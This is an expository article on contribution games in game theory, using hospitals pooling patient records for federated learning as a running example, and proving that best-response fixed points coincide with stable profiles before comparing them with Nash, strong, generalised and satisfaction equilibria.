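# Best-response fixed points and stable outcomes in contribution games

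## Contributions, requirements and best responses

In game theory, a contribution game models a group whose members each decide how much to contribute to a shared resource. Each member wants to reach its own target while contributing as little as possible, and the amount it needs to contribute depends on what the others contribute. Contributions may be money, effort, electrical power or data. In a standard example, hospitals pool patient records to train a shared diagnostic model, and each wants a certain accuracy on its own patients while contributing as few records as it can.

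Hospitals have good reason to pool their patient records. The United States had more than 2 million new cancer cases in 2025, but even California, the state with the most, sees only about a tenth of those patients, according to *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026). Cost, privacy and regulation make it hard to copy all the records into one place. In federated learning, each hospital instead trains a shared model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes in the model to a central server. The server averages these changes into a new shared model and sends it back for another round, so the records never leave the hospital. The name comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), by McMahan, Moore and colleagues, who developed the method at Google for mobile phones, where the private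 data were people's photographs and typed messages.

Here, a hospital's contribution is the number of its own records that it uses for training. Someone has to label and clean each record, and the computing takes time and money. There is also some privacy risk, since an outsider may be able to infer facts about patients from the model changes that the hospital sends. Every participant can use the finished model, however much it contributed. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, conclude that each participant has a motive to reduce its contribution as soon as it has met its own target, and that these reductions can slow training and eventually exhaust the pool.

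Economists and philosophers call this free riding, which means enjoying what others produce while contributing little or nothing oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* includes among the usual conditions that a member probably loses more by contributing than it gains from its own contribution. Contribution games differ on this point. A hospital that nobody helped would still find it worthwhile to use its own records, because it needs the accuracy. It cuts back only as far as the others' records make up the difference, and if they cut back, it has to contribute more. Much of the theory concerns the contribution levels at which these adjustments can stop.

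### The model

*One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) introduced the framework of requirements and least contributions for data pooling. Each player i, from 1 to k, chooses a contribution θi ≥ 0, and the contribution profile θ = (θ1, ..., θk) lists everyone's choices. Player i receives a benefit ui(θ), which depends on its own contribution and everyone else's, and has a requirement μi, the minimum benefit it needs. For a hospital, ui(θ) might be the expected accuracy of the shared model on its own patients, and μi might be 0.9. Players may have different requirements, and the same profile may give one player a high benefit and another a low one.

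A profile is feasible if every player meets its requirement, that is, if ui(θ) ≥ μi for every i. This is a weak condition. A profile can be feasible even if every hospital uses ten times the records it needs, or if one hospital contributes nearly all the records.

Blum and colleagues add two assumptions. The first is that a player's benefit never falls when any player, itself included, contributes more. The second is that every player is self-sufficient, meaning it can meet its requirement alone; ϑi denotes a contribution with which player i does so. Self-sufficiency is mathematically convenient but limits what the model describes. Learning theory supports it as long as a hospital can keep collecting cases, since enough examples will give any reasonable accuracy. It fits badly for rare diseases, where the motive for pooling is strongest, because a single hospital may not see enough patients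 to build an accurate model, as Ellrott and colleagues point out. The game therefore describes hospitals that could collect enough cases alone but would rather not pay to do so.

Given what the others contribute, player i can now work out the least it has to do. Its best response is the smallest contribution with which it meets its requirement:

fi(θ) = the smallest x ≥ 0 such that ui(x, θ−i) ≥ μi,

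where θ−i stands for the contributions of everyone except player i. Player i's present contribution plays no part in the calculation. The best response also never exceeds ϑi: an amount that suffices without help still suffices with it, since help never lowers the benefit.

The best-response map f(θ) = (f1(θ), ..., fk(θ)) simultaneously replaces every player's contribution with its best response. Each player responds to the others' old contributions, but those contributions change at the same time, so a player that aimed exactly at its requirement may miss it.

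A fixed point is a profile that the map leaves unchanged, f(θ) = θ, so each player's best response to the others is the contribution it already makes. A map need not have a fixed point. For example, adding 1 changes every number. In contribution games, the fixed points are exactly the stable profiles, which are the feasible profiles in which no player can cut its own contribution and still meet its requirement (the next section gives the proof). Blum and colleagues call such a profile a stable equilibrium.

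The word "equilibrium" refers to an idea from the mathematician John Nash. In his games, each player has a payoff, a number that measures how well the outcome suits it, and wants that number as high as possible. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no player can raise its own payoff by changing only its own action. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, described each player's strategy in an equilibrium as "optimal against those of the others". Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, had already defined the idea in the form used here. One profile "counters" another if every player's strategy in the first is the best it could do against the others' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a profile that counters itself, so it is a fixed point of the map that sends each profile to those that counter it. Nash's map sends a profile to a whole set of profiles because a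 player may have several equally good replies, whereas the smallest sufficient contribution is a single number.

Contribution games replace the payoff that players maximize in Nash's games with a requirement that they must meet. In work on data pooling, Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, prefer a model in which each participant weighs its payoff against its cost and has no fixed target, partly because the version that requires a minimum payoff may have no equilibrium.

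### Two hospitals

The smallest interesting case has two players. Suppose two hospitals would each need the same number of records if they worked alone, and take that number as the unit, so that a contribution of 1 means "enough to manage alone". Suppose also that the other hospital's records are worth half as much to each as its own, because the two treat somewhat different patients. Then

u1 = θ1 + θ2/2 and u2 = θ2 + θ1/2,

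and both requirements are 1.

The exact half was chosen to make the arithmetic easy, but the direction of the effect is real. Procaccia and colleagues trained a classifier on a public set of handwritten characters, holding the total number of examples fixed and varying how many came from each of two participants. They repeated the training 100 times. The first participant's loss, which measures the model's error on that participant's data, fell steadily as its share of the examples rose.

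Adding up contributions with fixed weights is also a simplification. Blum and colleagues use this linear form, u(θ) = Wθ, as one of three running examples, where the entry Wij of the weight table W is how much player j's effort helps player i. In the pair, W has 1 on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere. Such weights could arise if a player earns a reward each time anybody's sampling turns up a case of a given type, in proportion to how common that type is among the player's own cases. Two players with similar patients would then help each other a good deal, and two with no case types in common would not help each other at all.

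Accuracy behaves differently, because seeing the same type of case a second time may teach a model nothing. For that Blum and colleagues have a second form, in which the model is right about every type of case that someone has sampled and guesses between two labels on the rest. Player i's expected accuracy is then

ui(θ) = 1 − ½ Σx qix Πj (1 − qjx)^θj,

where qjx is the probability that a record drawn by player j is of type x. The product is the chance that nobody has drawn that type yet, and the ½ is there because a guess is wrong half the time. Here extra records bring less and less. The linear form is enough for the pair.

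Hospital 1 meets its requirement when θ1 + θ2/2 ≥ 1, so it must contribute at least 1 − θ2/2. Contributions cannot be negative, so its best response is max(0, 1 − θ2/2), and hospital 2's is max(0, 1 − θ1/2). Each record that one hospital adds lowers the other's best response by half a record, until that response reaches zero.

| Profile (θ1, θ2) | Benefits (u1, u2) | Feasible? | Best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
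| (1, 1) | (3/2, 3/2) | yes | (1/2, 1/2) |
| (1/2, 1/2) | (3/4, 3/4) | no | (3/4, 3/4) |
| (1, 1/2) | (5/4, 1) | yes | (3/4, 1/2) |
| (2/3, 2/3) | (1, 1) | yes | (2/3, 2/3) |

In the first row, each hospital uses as many records as it would alone, and both get more benefit than they need. Either could halve its contribution and still meet its requirement if the other stayed at 1, but if both do so at once they reach the second row, where neither has enough. The third row is feasible, with hospital 2 exactly meeting its requirement and hospital 1 exceeding its own by 1/4. But hospital 1 would cut its contribution to 3/4, which would leave hospital 2 with a benefit of 7/8, short of its requirement.

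The last row is the fixed point, where each contribution is the best response to the other, so θ1 = 1 − θ2/2 and θ2 = 1 − θ1/2. Substituting the second equation into the first gives θ1 = 1 − ½(1 − θ1/2) = ½ + θ1/4, so ¾θ1 = ½ and θ1 = 2/3. By symmetry, θ2 = 2/3 as well. Each hospital then gets a benefit of 2/3 from its own records and 1/3 from the other's, which add up to exactly the 1 it requires.

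There is no other fixed point. A best response in this game is at most 1, so the reply to it is at least ½, and the "max(0, ...)" has no effect. Any fixed point must therefore solve the two equations above, which have a single solution.

The two hospitals contribute 4/3 in total, compared with 2 if each worked alone. If the unit were 1,000 records, each would use about 667, and together they would save about 667. Neither can contribute less without missing its target.

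The same rule appears outside machine learning. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, study people in a network who benefit from their neighbours' efforts as well as their own. For example, each flat in a block gains some warmth from the heating next door. A player's best response is max(0, 1 − δ × the neighbours' total effort), where δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far a neighbour's effort substitutes for the player's own. Two neighbours with δ = ½ respond to each other as the two hospitals do, although they maximise a payoff and have no requirement to meet.

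### A ring of three

In the second example, three players stand in a ring, with player 1 before player 2, player 2 before player 3, and player 3 before player 1. Each contributes either one unit or nothing. A player's requirement is met exactly when that player or the one before it contributes.

Blum and colleagues built the ring from a small learning problem in which one player's data can help a second player whose own data doesn't help the first. Each player has a hidden coin, tossed once, and all of a player's records are copies of a single item. The player's own coin decides which of two possible items this is, and the coin of the player before it decides the item's correct label, 0 or 1. Player 2 therefore needs to know how player 1's coin fell to classify its item correctly. It can find out by drawing a record of its own, because the label shows player 1's coin. A record drawn by player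 1 works equally well, because the item on it depends on player 1's coin. A record drawn by player 3 doesn't help, because it shows only the coins of players 3 and 2.

Player i has ui(θ) = 1 if θi = 1 or θi−1 = 1, where i − 1 is the player before i in the ring. Otherwise ui(θ) = ½, because a player without the information must guess between two labels. Every requirement is 1, and each player is self-sufficient because one record of its own is enough. A player's best response is to contribute nothing if the player before it contributes, and one unit otherwise.

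Later sections return to both examples. The pair can adjust their contributions by any fraction of a unit, while the players in the ring, as defined so far, can contribute only whole units. Whether the ring has a stable profile depends on whether its players may contribute part of a unit, and on how much that part is worth to the next player.

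## Why a fixed point is a profile that nobody can cut

The proof that fixed points and stable profiles coincide in every contribution game takes only a few lines, but it needs an exact definition. A profile θ is stable if two conditions hold:

1. Every player meets its requirement: ui(θ) ≥ μi for every i.
2. No player can cut alone: for every i and every x with 0 ≤ x < θi, ui(x, θ−i) < μi.

If players can contribute only whole units, x runs over the whole numbers below θi.

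### The proof

When the others contribute θ−i, let Si be the set of amounts that would be enough for player i, that is, all x ≥ 0 with ui(x, θ−i) ≥ μi. Player i's best response fi(θ) is the smallest amount in Si.

Suppose first that θ is a fixed point.

- For every player i, θi = fi(θ), so θi is the smallest member of Si.
- Since θi is a member of Si, ui(θ) ≥ μi. This is condition 1.
- No x below θi is a member of Si, so ui(x, θ−i) < μi for every such x. This is condition 2, so θ is stable.

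Now suppose that θ is stable.

- By condition 1, θi is a member of Si.
- By condition 2, nothing below θi is a member of Si.
- So θi is the smallest member of Si, which means fi(θ) = θi. This holds for every player, so f(θ) = θ.

Blum and colleagues give only the first half of this argument, because they want to show that stable profiles exist, and finding a fixed point is enough for that. The second half is needed to show that a game has no stable profile, or only one. For example, the two hospitals have only one fixed point, so they have only one stable profile.

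### What the proof relies on

The proof assumes that Si has a smallest member, but it does not assume self-sufficiency or that contributions never hurt. If a player needs strictly more than 1 unit, it can slightly reduce any sufficient contribution and still meet its requirement. It therefore has no best response, and the game has no stable profile. Defining the best response as 1, the limit of the sufficient amounts, would not help, because even if the map then had a fixed point, the player would contribute 1 there and miss its requirement.

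The two hospitals would have the same problem if each wanted a benefit strictly greater than 1. The problem disappears when the requirement is "at least 1" and a player's benefit varies continuously with its own contribution, because the limiting amount is then enough. It also cannot arise with whole units, because any non-empty set of non-negative whole numbers has a smallest member. Procaccia and colleagues allow only whole numbers of records, so their participants always have a smallest sufficient number.

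Condition 1 is needed because condition 2 alone would allow some very bad profiles. At (0, 0), neither hospital has a usable model, but condition 2 holds because neither contributes anything it could cut. At (1/2, 1/2), both hospitals already fall short, and condition 2 holds because a cut would only make that worse. Neither profile is a fixed point, because each hospital's best response is to contribute more.

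Procaccia and colleagues derive condition 1 from payoffs rather than including it in their definition of equilibrium. A participant receives 1 if it reaches its accuracy target and 0 otherwise, minus the cost of its records. They assume that reaching the target alone would cost less than 1. A participant that missed its target would have a payoff of at most 0 and could get a positive one by collecting enough records itself, so every participant reaches its target in equilibrium. If reaching the target alone cost 1.2, a participant with no help would do better to contribute nothing, so it would be an equilibrium for everyone to contribute nothing.

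Condition 2 covers every smaller contribution, not only slightly smaller ones. Suppose a hospital reaches its target accuracy with its first 1,000 records, but the next few hundred come from a faulty scanner and push accuracy below the target, and accuracy recovers only at 2,000. A hospital that uses 2,000 records cannot drop ten of them, but it can drop 1,000. Its best response is 1,000, so 2,000 is not part of any stable profile. If adding its own records never lowers a hospital's benefit, only small cuts need to be checked, because when a slightly smaller contribution misses the target, every contribution below it does too. With whole units, testing θi − 1 is enough.

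### Cuts by a group

The definition of a stable profile considers one player at a time, but players can also cut together, as the hospitals did when they moved from (1, 1) to (1/2, 1/2). If others' contributions never hurt, every player who takes part in a joint cut from a stable profile misses its requirement.

To derive this from the definitions, let θ be stable, and suppose that a group of players all cut their contributions while everyone else stays put. Call the new profile θ′, and suppose that some member i of the group still meets its requirement, so that ui(θ′i, θ′−i) ≥ μi. The other players contribute at least as much in θ as in θ′, and their contributions never hurt, so

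ui(θ′i, θ−i) ≥ ui(θ′i, θ′−i) ≥ μi.

Player i could therefore have cut to θ′i alone, which contradicts condition 2.

In the pair, if hospital 1 alone cuts from 2/3 to 0.6, its benefit falls from 1 to about 0.93. If hospital 2 also cuts to 0.6, each hospital's benefit falls further, to 0.9.

The inequality above can fail without the proviso. Suppose two people are on separate phone calls in the same room, and to be understood, each must speak at a volume of at least 1 and at least as loudly as the other. If both speak at volume 2, neither can lower their voice alone, so the profile is stable. But both can drop to volume 1 together and still be understood. The inequality fails here because each person's volume makes it harder for the other to be understood.

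Robert Aumann introduced the idea of a strong equilibrium in 1959. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960) defines a strong equilibrium point as a profile from which no group of players can change strategies so that every member gains while the remaining players act as before. In a contribution game, suppose that each player would rather meet its requirement than miss it and, when it meets it, would rather contribute less. In a stable profile everyone already meets its requirement, so a player can gain only by contributing less and still meeting it. No group of players can all do this in a stable profile, so every stable profile is a strong equilibrium.

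Braggion, Gatti and colleagues (2015), in *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies*, note that many games have no strong equilibrium, and that critics find the concept too demanding because it lets players communicate privately without limit. Stable profiles nevertheless satisfy a stricter version, which Braggion and colleagues call super strong, meaning that no group can make one member better off without making another worse off. If a group could help one member without hurting another, no member would contribute more and at least one would contribute less. By the argument above, that member could have cut alone, which nobody can do at a stable profile.

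*Pay or Play* (Oren, Schapira and Tennenholtz, 2013) proves a similar result for all-or-nothing choices. Each player either pays a fixed cost or takes its chances, at a cost that never falls as more of the others take their chances too. One example is computer owners deciding whether to buy protection against a virus. No group of players can all gain by moving together from a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, to another definite set of choices. The proof again shows that if a group would gain by giving up payment together, any one member would gain by giving it up alone. Ruling out changes that help one player and hurt nobody requires an extra condition, because a player may be indifferent between paying and not paying while its choice matters a great deal to the others. Contribution games have no such ties, since a player that meets its requirement always prefers to contribute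 less.

There are three ways round the group-cut result, and each involves something that the basic model leaves out.

Players in a stable profile may still all gain by agreeing on a lottery. Blum and colleagues describe two players whose cases fall into the same two equally common types, and who each need an expected accuracy of 3/4. A single record from either player is enough for both, because the model then gets one type right and guesses on the other. A fractional contribution p means drawing one record with probability p. If both players contribute p, their accuracy is 1/2 + p/2 − p²/8, which reaches 3/4 at p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. This profile is stable. If the players instead toss a coin to decide who draws a record, each contributes only 1/2 on average. This is not a joint cut, because whoever loses the toss contributes more than before.

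Side payments can have a similar effect. Suppose a central hospital and two clinics each need a benefit of 1. The hospital's records count in full for both clinics, and the clinics' records count in full for the hospital, but neither clinic's records help the other clinic. If each clinic contributes 1 and the hospital contributes nothing, the profile is stable. The hospital could meet everyone's need by contributing 1, but it would be worse off. If each clinic pays the hospital the cost of 0.6 units, the hospital receives the cost of 1.2 units and contributes only 1, while each clinic saves the cost of 0.4 units, so all three gain.

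The result also depends on each player choosing a single number. In *Strategic Cooperation in Cost Sharing Games*, Hoefer (2010) studies players who have requirements, as here, but divide their payments among several resources. Suppose ten players could all use either of two machines, one costing 10 and the other 1, and each pays 1 towards the expensive one. None of them can save by switching alone, since buying the cheap machine would also cost 1. Together they could buy it for 0.1 each. Every player's total payment would fall, but payments towards the cheap machine would rise, so the others would no longer be contributing at least as much towards every resource before the change as after it. Hoefer shows that an ordinary equilibrium in such games can cost more than the cheapest solution by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of players, whereas a strong equilibrium, if one exists,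 always has the lowest possible total cost.

### Minimal profiles

A feasible profile is minimal if no player or group of players can contribute less without leaving some player's requirement unmet. When others' contributions never hurt a player, every stable profile is minimal. If a lower profile were also feasible, the players who contribute less in it could cut together and still meet their requirements, which the group-cut result rules out.

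The converse is false, since a feasible profile can be minimal without being stable. Suppose three players in a ring contribute whole units, and each needs a unit either from itself or from the player before it. The profile (1, 1, 0) is feasible because players 1 and 2 each have their own unit and player 3 benefits from player 2's. It is also minimal, because player 1 falls short without its own unit and player 3 falls short without player 2's. But it is not stable, because player 1's unit already serves player 2, who can therefore cut its own. This happens even though the profile uses the fewest units that can serve all three players, since one unit serves only two of them.

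A minimal profile rules out a cut that would harm any player, but a player deciding whether to cut considers only its own requirement. Player 2's unit is useful only to player 3.

This can also happen when contributions need not be whole units. In the pair, the profile (1, 1/2) from the earlier table is minimal, since hospital 2 only just meets its requirement and any cut by either hospital would leave hospital 2 short. But hospital 1 gets more benefit than it needs, so it would cut its contribution. Keeping such a profile in place would take a contract, a payment or some goodwill. A later section covers how much the members of a group can lose in total by settling for a stable profile.

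### Why nobody gains by giving more

In the textbook theory of public goods, people who act separately contribute too little, and everyone would be better off if they all gave more. In *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, Golub (2025) describes players who each lose by making an effort, such as investing in clean energy, and gain from the efforts of others. In the only equilibrium, nobody makes an effort.

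Suppose two towns share a river, and each unit of clean-up costs the town that does it 1 and brings each town a benefit of 0.6. A town that cleans up alone loses 0.4 per unit, so neither does. If both clean up one unit, each gains 0.2. *A Network Approach to Public Goods* (Elliott and Golub, 2021) tests for such gains using how much of its own effort each player would give in return for one unit of another's. Here each town would give up to 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 units. Two players can both gain by starting to contribute whenever the product of their rates is more than 1, and here it is 2.25.

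No such bargain is available at the hospitals' stable profile. If both hospitals added records, both would have higher costs and exceed their requirements, and neither values the excess. This would be true even if each hospital valued the other's records twice as much as its own. One hospital can gain from the other's extra records only by cutting its own contribution, so any gain to one comes with a higher cost to the other.

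This depends heavily on players placing no value on anything above the requirement. Procaccia and colleagues defend the assumption by showing that, under some regularity conditions, a target can stand in for a smooth trade-off between accuracy and cost. The target is the point where a little more accuracy is no longer worth its cost to the player. But the defence covers only a player's own choice, with the others' contributions held fixed.

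Suppose instead that the hospitals valued extra accuracy smoothly, and had stopped at (2/3, 2/3) because one more record was worth just what it cost. If each then added a few records, the value of its own would roughly cover their cost, and the other's would add half as much value at no cost to it. Both would gain, as the towns do. Yet the best responses near that point could be the same as in the game with fixed targets, where the hospitals gain nothing from a joint increase. A fixed target reasonably describes a hospital that must pass a regulator's accuracy test, but less so one that wants the most accurate diagnoses it can afford.

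## How this differs from ordinary Nash equilibrium

In Nash's games, each player chooses from a fixed set of actions, and the others' choices affect only how much utility each action gives. In a contribution game, the others' choices also determine which actions meet a player's requirement. For example, hospital 1 must contribute at least 2/3 when hospital 2 contributes 2/3, and at least 1 if hospital 2 withdraws its records.

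Games like this need a slightly different notion of equilibrium, called a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which every player's action is one that the others' actions permit, and no other permitted action would suit that player better. The economist Gérard Debreu published the idea in 1952. According to HET Website's *Existence of Equilibrium*, he was working at the Cowles Commission, where economists hoped to prove that a whole economy of linked markets can be in equilibrium. A shopper in such an economy has the same kind of problem as a hospital, since the baskets a shopper can afford depend on prices, which depend on what everyone else buys and sells.

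In a contribution game, player i can choose only from Si, the set of sufficient amounts from the proof in the last section, and the best choice is the smallest. A profile is therefore a generalised Nash equilibrium exactly when every θi is the smallest member of Si, which is also the condition for the profile to be a fixed point and to be stable.

J. B. Rosen's 1965 version gives a different result because all players share a single set of permitted profiles, and a player may make only changes that keep the whole profile in that set. Suppose a contract forbids each hospital from making any change that leaves either hospital short. The minimal profile (1, 1/2) is then an equilibrium, although hospital 1 would cut its contribution without the contract. So is every profile on the line from (2/3, 2/3) to (2, 0), and on the matching line from (2/3, 2/3) to (0, 2). At (2, 0), hospital 1 makes the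 entire contribution.

If larger contributions by others never make a player's requirement harder to meet, the equilibria under such a shared rule are exactly the minimal feasible profiles. At an equilibrium, no player can contribute less without leaving someone's requirement unmet. If a lower profile were feasible, some player could cut their contribution to its level in that profile while the others changed nothing. Everyone else would still contribute at least as much as in the lower profile, so all the requirements would still hold, contradicting the equilibrium. The rest of this section covers players who consider only their own requirement.

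### Meeting a requirement and meeting it cheaply

Radio engineers arrived at the same distinction between feasible and stable profiles. A phone call needs a certain data rate and gains little from a higher one, so in *Quality-Of-Service Provisioning in Decentralized Networks* (2011), Perlaza, Tembine and colleagues described games whose players want only to satisfy a condition. A satisfaction equilibrium is a profile in which every player's condition holds. In *Bayesian Rationality in Satisfaction Games* (2023), White, Rynkiewicz and colleagues credit the original idea to Ross and Chaib-draa, who had defined it for players that each want a specified level of utility.

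In a contribution game, the satisfaction equilibria are the feasible profiles. Perlaza and colleagues call them equilibria because a player who cares only whether its condition holds has no reason to move once it does. By this definition, even the wasteful profile (1, 1) is an equilibrium for the two hospitals.

To choose among these profiles, Perlaza and colleagues attach an effort to each action. In an efficient satisfaction equilibrium, every player meets its condition with the least effort that the others' actions allow. These profiles are the generalised Nash equilibria of the game in which each player minimises its effort subject to its condition. Rose, Perlaza and colleagues (2012), in *Distributed Power Allocation with SINR Constraints Using Trial and Error Learning*, describe them as profiles in which all players are satisfied and none can lower its effort by changing alone. When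 effort is the player's contribution, these are the two requirements for a stable profile.

The match depends on what the players minimise. If every action took the same effort, any satisfaction equilibrium would be efficient. In an example from Perlaza and colleagues, a generalised Nash equilibrium serves only one of two radio transmitters although both could be served, but those transmitters maximise performance instead of minimising effort.

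Feasible profiles are also more common than stable ones. When players are self-sufficient and contributions never hurt, the profile in which each player contributes what it would need alone is feasible. Perlaza and colleagues point out that a game can have a satisfaction equilibrium but no generalised Nash equilibrium.

### When an unserved player cannot help itself

Perlaza and colleagues use a two-by-two game to show what can go wrong if we keep Nash's definition and give each player a payoff of 1 when it meets its requirement and 0 when it does not. Each cell lists player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

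| | Player 2: first action | Player 2: second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: first action** | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| **Player 1: second action** | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The top right cell serves both players, so neither can gain by moving, and it is a Nash equilibrium. The bottom left cell is also a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 already gets its payoff of 1, and player 2 gets 0 from either action as long as player 1 plays the second action. Player 1 could serve them both by switching, but only if player 2 switched at the same time.

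The bottom left cell is not a generalised Nash equilibrium, since player 2 has no permitted action there. White and colleagues describe a looser concept, the generalised satisfaction equilibrium, in which some players may be unsatisfied as long as none of them could become satisfied by changing only their own action. When nobody randomises, these equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game with payoffs of 0 and 1, and the bottom left cell is one of them.

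This problem arises because player 2 depends on player 1. If both players were self-sufficient, an unserved player could always switch to an action that serves it, so every Nash equilibrium of the 0-and-1 game would serve everyone. But every feasible profile would still be an equilibrium, however wasteful, because a served player gets the same payoff no matter how much it contributes. Ordinary payoffs can yield the stable profiles only if they decrease as a player contributes more.

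### Turning requirements into payoffs

Let vi be player i's gain from meeting its requirement and ci its cost per unit contributed. Its payoff is vi − ciθi if it meets the requirement and −ciθi otherwise. Procaccia and colleagues set every vi to 1 and assume that each participant would rather meet its target alone than contribute nothing and miss it, which here means ciϑi < vi. If, in addition, others' contributions never make a player's requirement harder to meet, the Nash equilibria of this ordinary game are exactly the stable profiles.

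Half of the proof uses the argument from the last section: a player that missed its requirement would gain by contributing ϑi, so every player meets its requirement in a Nash equilibrium. In equilibrium, no player can contribute less and still meet its requirement, because it would then save money by doing so.

Every stable profile is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its contribution alone. A player that contributes more pays more and gains nothing. A player that contributes less loses vi and saves at most ciθi. Since a best response never exceeds ϑi, that saving is at most ciϑi, which is less than vi.

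Rose and colleagues use the same type of payoff for radio transmitters. Up to a scaling factor, a transmitter's payoff is the share of its maximum power that it leaves unused, plus a bonus β if its signal is clear enough. The unused share is at most 1, so a transmitter whose bonus exceeds 1 gets a higher payoff from being served at full power than from going unserved. Rose and colleagues need a bonus greater than the number of transmitters to show that their learning rule settles on an equilibrium that serves as many transmitters as any other. With a bonus that large, serving one more transmitter is worth more than all the power the group could save.

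The assumption that players find it worthwhile to meet their targets alone is stronger than self-sufficiency. A self-sufficient player can meet its requirement without help, but it may not find doing so worthwhile.

### A footbridge that costs 12

A threshold public good is one that a group gets only if its contributions reach a fixed total. Suppose a footbridge costs 12 and is worth 5 to each of four neighbours. Together they value it at 20, so it is worth building, but they lose whatever they have paid if the total falls short. Each neighbour's requirement is θ1 + θ2 + θ3 + θ4 ≥ 12, where θi is neighbour i's contribution. Any of them could meet it alone by paying 12, but none would, because the bridge is worth only 5 to each.

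| Profile | Total | Payoffs | Stable? | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | no | yes |
| (6, 2, 2, 2) | 12 | (−1, 3, 3, 3) | yes | no |
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | 12 | (2, 2, 2, 2) | yes | yes |
| (4, 4, 4, 4) | 16 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | no | no |

When nobody pays, a neighbour who acts alone can either pay less than 12 and lose the money, or pay 12 for the whole bridge and end up with 5 − 12 = −7. So everyone paying zero is a Nash equilibrium, although no bridge gets built. It is not stable, because it leaves every requirement unmet, and the best-response map sends it to (12, 12, 12, 12).

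At (6, 2, 2, 2), no neighbour can pay less without losing the bridge, so the profile is stable. But the first neighbour pays 6 for something worth 5 and would be better off paying nothing. The definition of a stable profile only covers cuts after which the player still meets its requirement, which amounts to assuming that the player wants to meet it at any price.

The stable profiles of this game are all the ways to split 12 among four people. The Nash equilibria are the splits in which nobody pays more than 5, plus the profile in which everyone pays 0. If payments must be whole units, only 125 of the 455 splits are Nash equilibria.

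In any contribution game with these payoffs, a stable profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when ciθi ≤ vi for every i, meaning that no player's cost of meeting its requirement exceeds the value of meeting it. A player in a stable profile can contribute less only by missing its requirement, and then it does best to contribute nothing and receive 0.

The two definitions agree again if the bridge is worth 13 to each neighbour. Everyone contributing zero is no longer a Nash equilibrium, because any neighbour would pay the full cost of 12 to gain 13. Every split of the cost is a Nash equilibrium, because nobody's share can exceed 12.

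Refunds do not get rid of the bad equilibrium. Suppose the bridge is again worth 5 to each neighbour, and they get their money back when the total falls short. All zeros is still an equilibrium, and now (2, 2, 2, 2) is one as well, since a neighbour completing the total alone would have to pay 6 for a bridge worth 5. A group could improve on either profile by acting together. Starting from all zeros, for example, three neighbours who each paid 4 would each gain 1.

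Hospitals can sometimes sustain a stable collaboration even when none would find it worthwhile to meet its target alone. Suppose that meeting the target is worth 0.8 to each of the two hospitals, in units where the contribution needed to meet it alone is 1. Neither would build a model by itself, so (0, 0) is a Nash equilibrium. But so is the stable profile (2/3, 2/3), where each contributes about 0.67 for a benefit of 0.8. Hospitals that treat a rare disease are in this position if each could in principle collect enough cases alone, but the effort would outweigh the benefit. Whether they pool their records may depend on whether each expects the other to.

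### Can a target stand in for a smooth trade-off?

Procaccia and colleagues defend fixed targets with a short calculation. Let A(m) be a participant's accuracy when it collects m records at cost c each. To reach a target accuracy at the lowest cost, the participant collects m* records, where A′(m*) = c/λ and λ is the marginal cost of raising the target. A participant with no target that maximises A(m) − (c/λ)m also collects m* records. The paper concludes that a participant with smooth benefits behaves as if it had a hard requirement.

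The calculation holds the others' records fixed, but the same target sometimes still gives the right answer when those records change. For example, if hospital 1 has the smooth payoff 2√(θ1 + θ2/2) − θ1, the derivative with respect to θ1 is 1/√(θ1 + θ2/2) − 1, which is zero when θ1 + θ2/2 = 1. The hospital's best response is therefore max(0, 1 − θ2/2), the same as under the requirement in the earlier example.

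A target is exact for any benefit that has diminishing returns and depends on one weighted sum with fixed weights. The value of another record then depends only on the size of the sum, so the player always stops contributing at the same sum, whoever supplied the rest. More generally, a target is exact if the value of a player's next record depends only on how much benefit the player already has. When that value also depends on who contributed what, a target chosen to fit one situation gives the wrong answer in others.

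The table compares three kinds of benefit. In each case, the smooth player pays 1 per unit and maximises benefit minus cost. The other player has a fixed target, set so that both players choose the same contribution when hospital 2 contributes 1.

| Hospital 1's benefit | Hospital 1's behaviour | Response to θ2 = 0 | θ2 = 1 | θ2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2√(θ1 + θ2/2) | smooth | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
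| | target of 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2√θ1 + 2√θ2 | smooth | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | target of 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2√(θ1(1 + θ2)) | smooth | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| | target of 4 | 4 | 2 | 4/5 |

In the middle case, the hospitals' records might cover different illnesses. Hospital 2's records improve the model but don't change how useful hospital 1's own records are, so the smooth hospital always contributes 1. The hospital with a target counts the improvement towards its target and contributes less.

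In the last case, each hospital's records are more informative when they can be compared with the other's. The smooth hospital contributes more when it gets more help, while the hospital with a target contributes less. If both hospitals had this benefit and smooth payoffs, each would always want to contribute one unit more than the other, and the game would have no equilibrium. With targets of 4, they would have a stable profile at about 1.56 units each. All three benefits increase smoothly with a hospital's own records, with diminishing returns, and the costs are linear, so the conditions that Procaccia and colleagues give do not rule out the cases in which the target fails.

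The claim is partly right. Any Nash equilibrium among smooth players whose benefits rise with their own contributions is a stable profile of the new game if each player's requirement equals its benefit at that equilibrium. No player can then cut its contribution without falling below its requirement. But one has to know the equilibrium before setting the requirements, and they may not predict what happens when a player's costs change or a new player joins.

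Even where a target is exact, players with smooth payoffs can gain from a joint increase. With the payoff 2√(θ1 + θ2/2) − θ1 and its mirror image, each hospital contributes 2/3 at the equilibrium and gets 2 − 2/3, or about 1.33. If both contributed 1.5, each would get 1.5.

### Giving out of income

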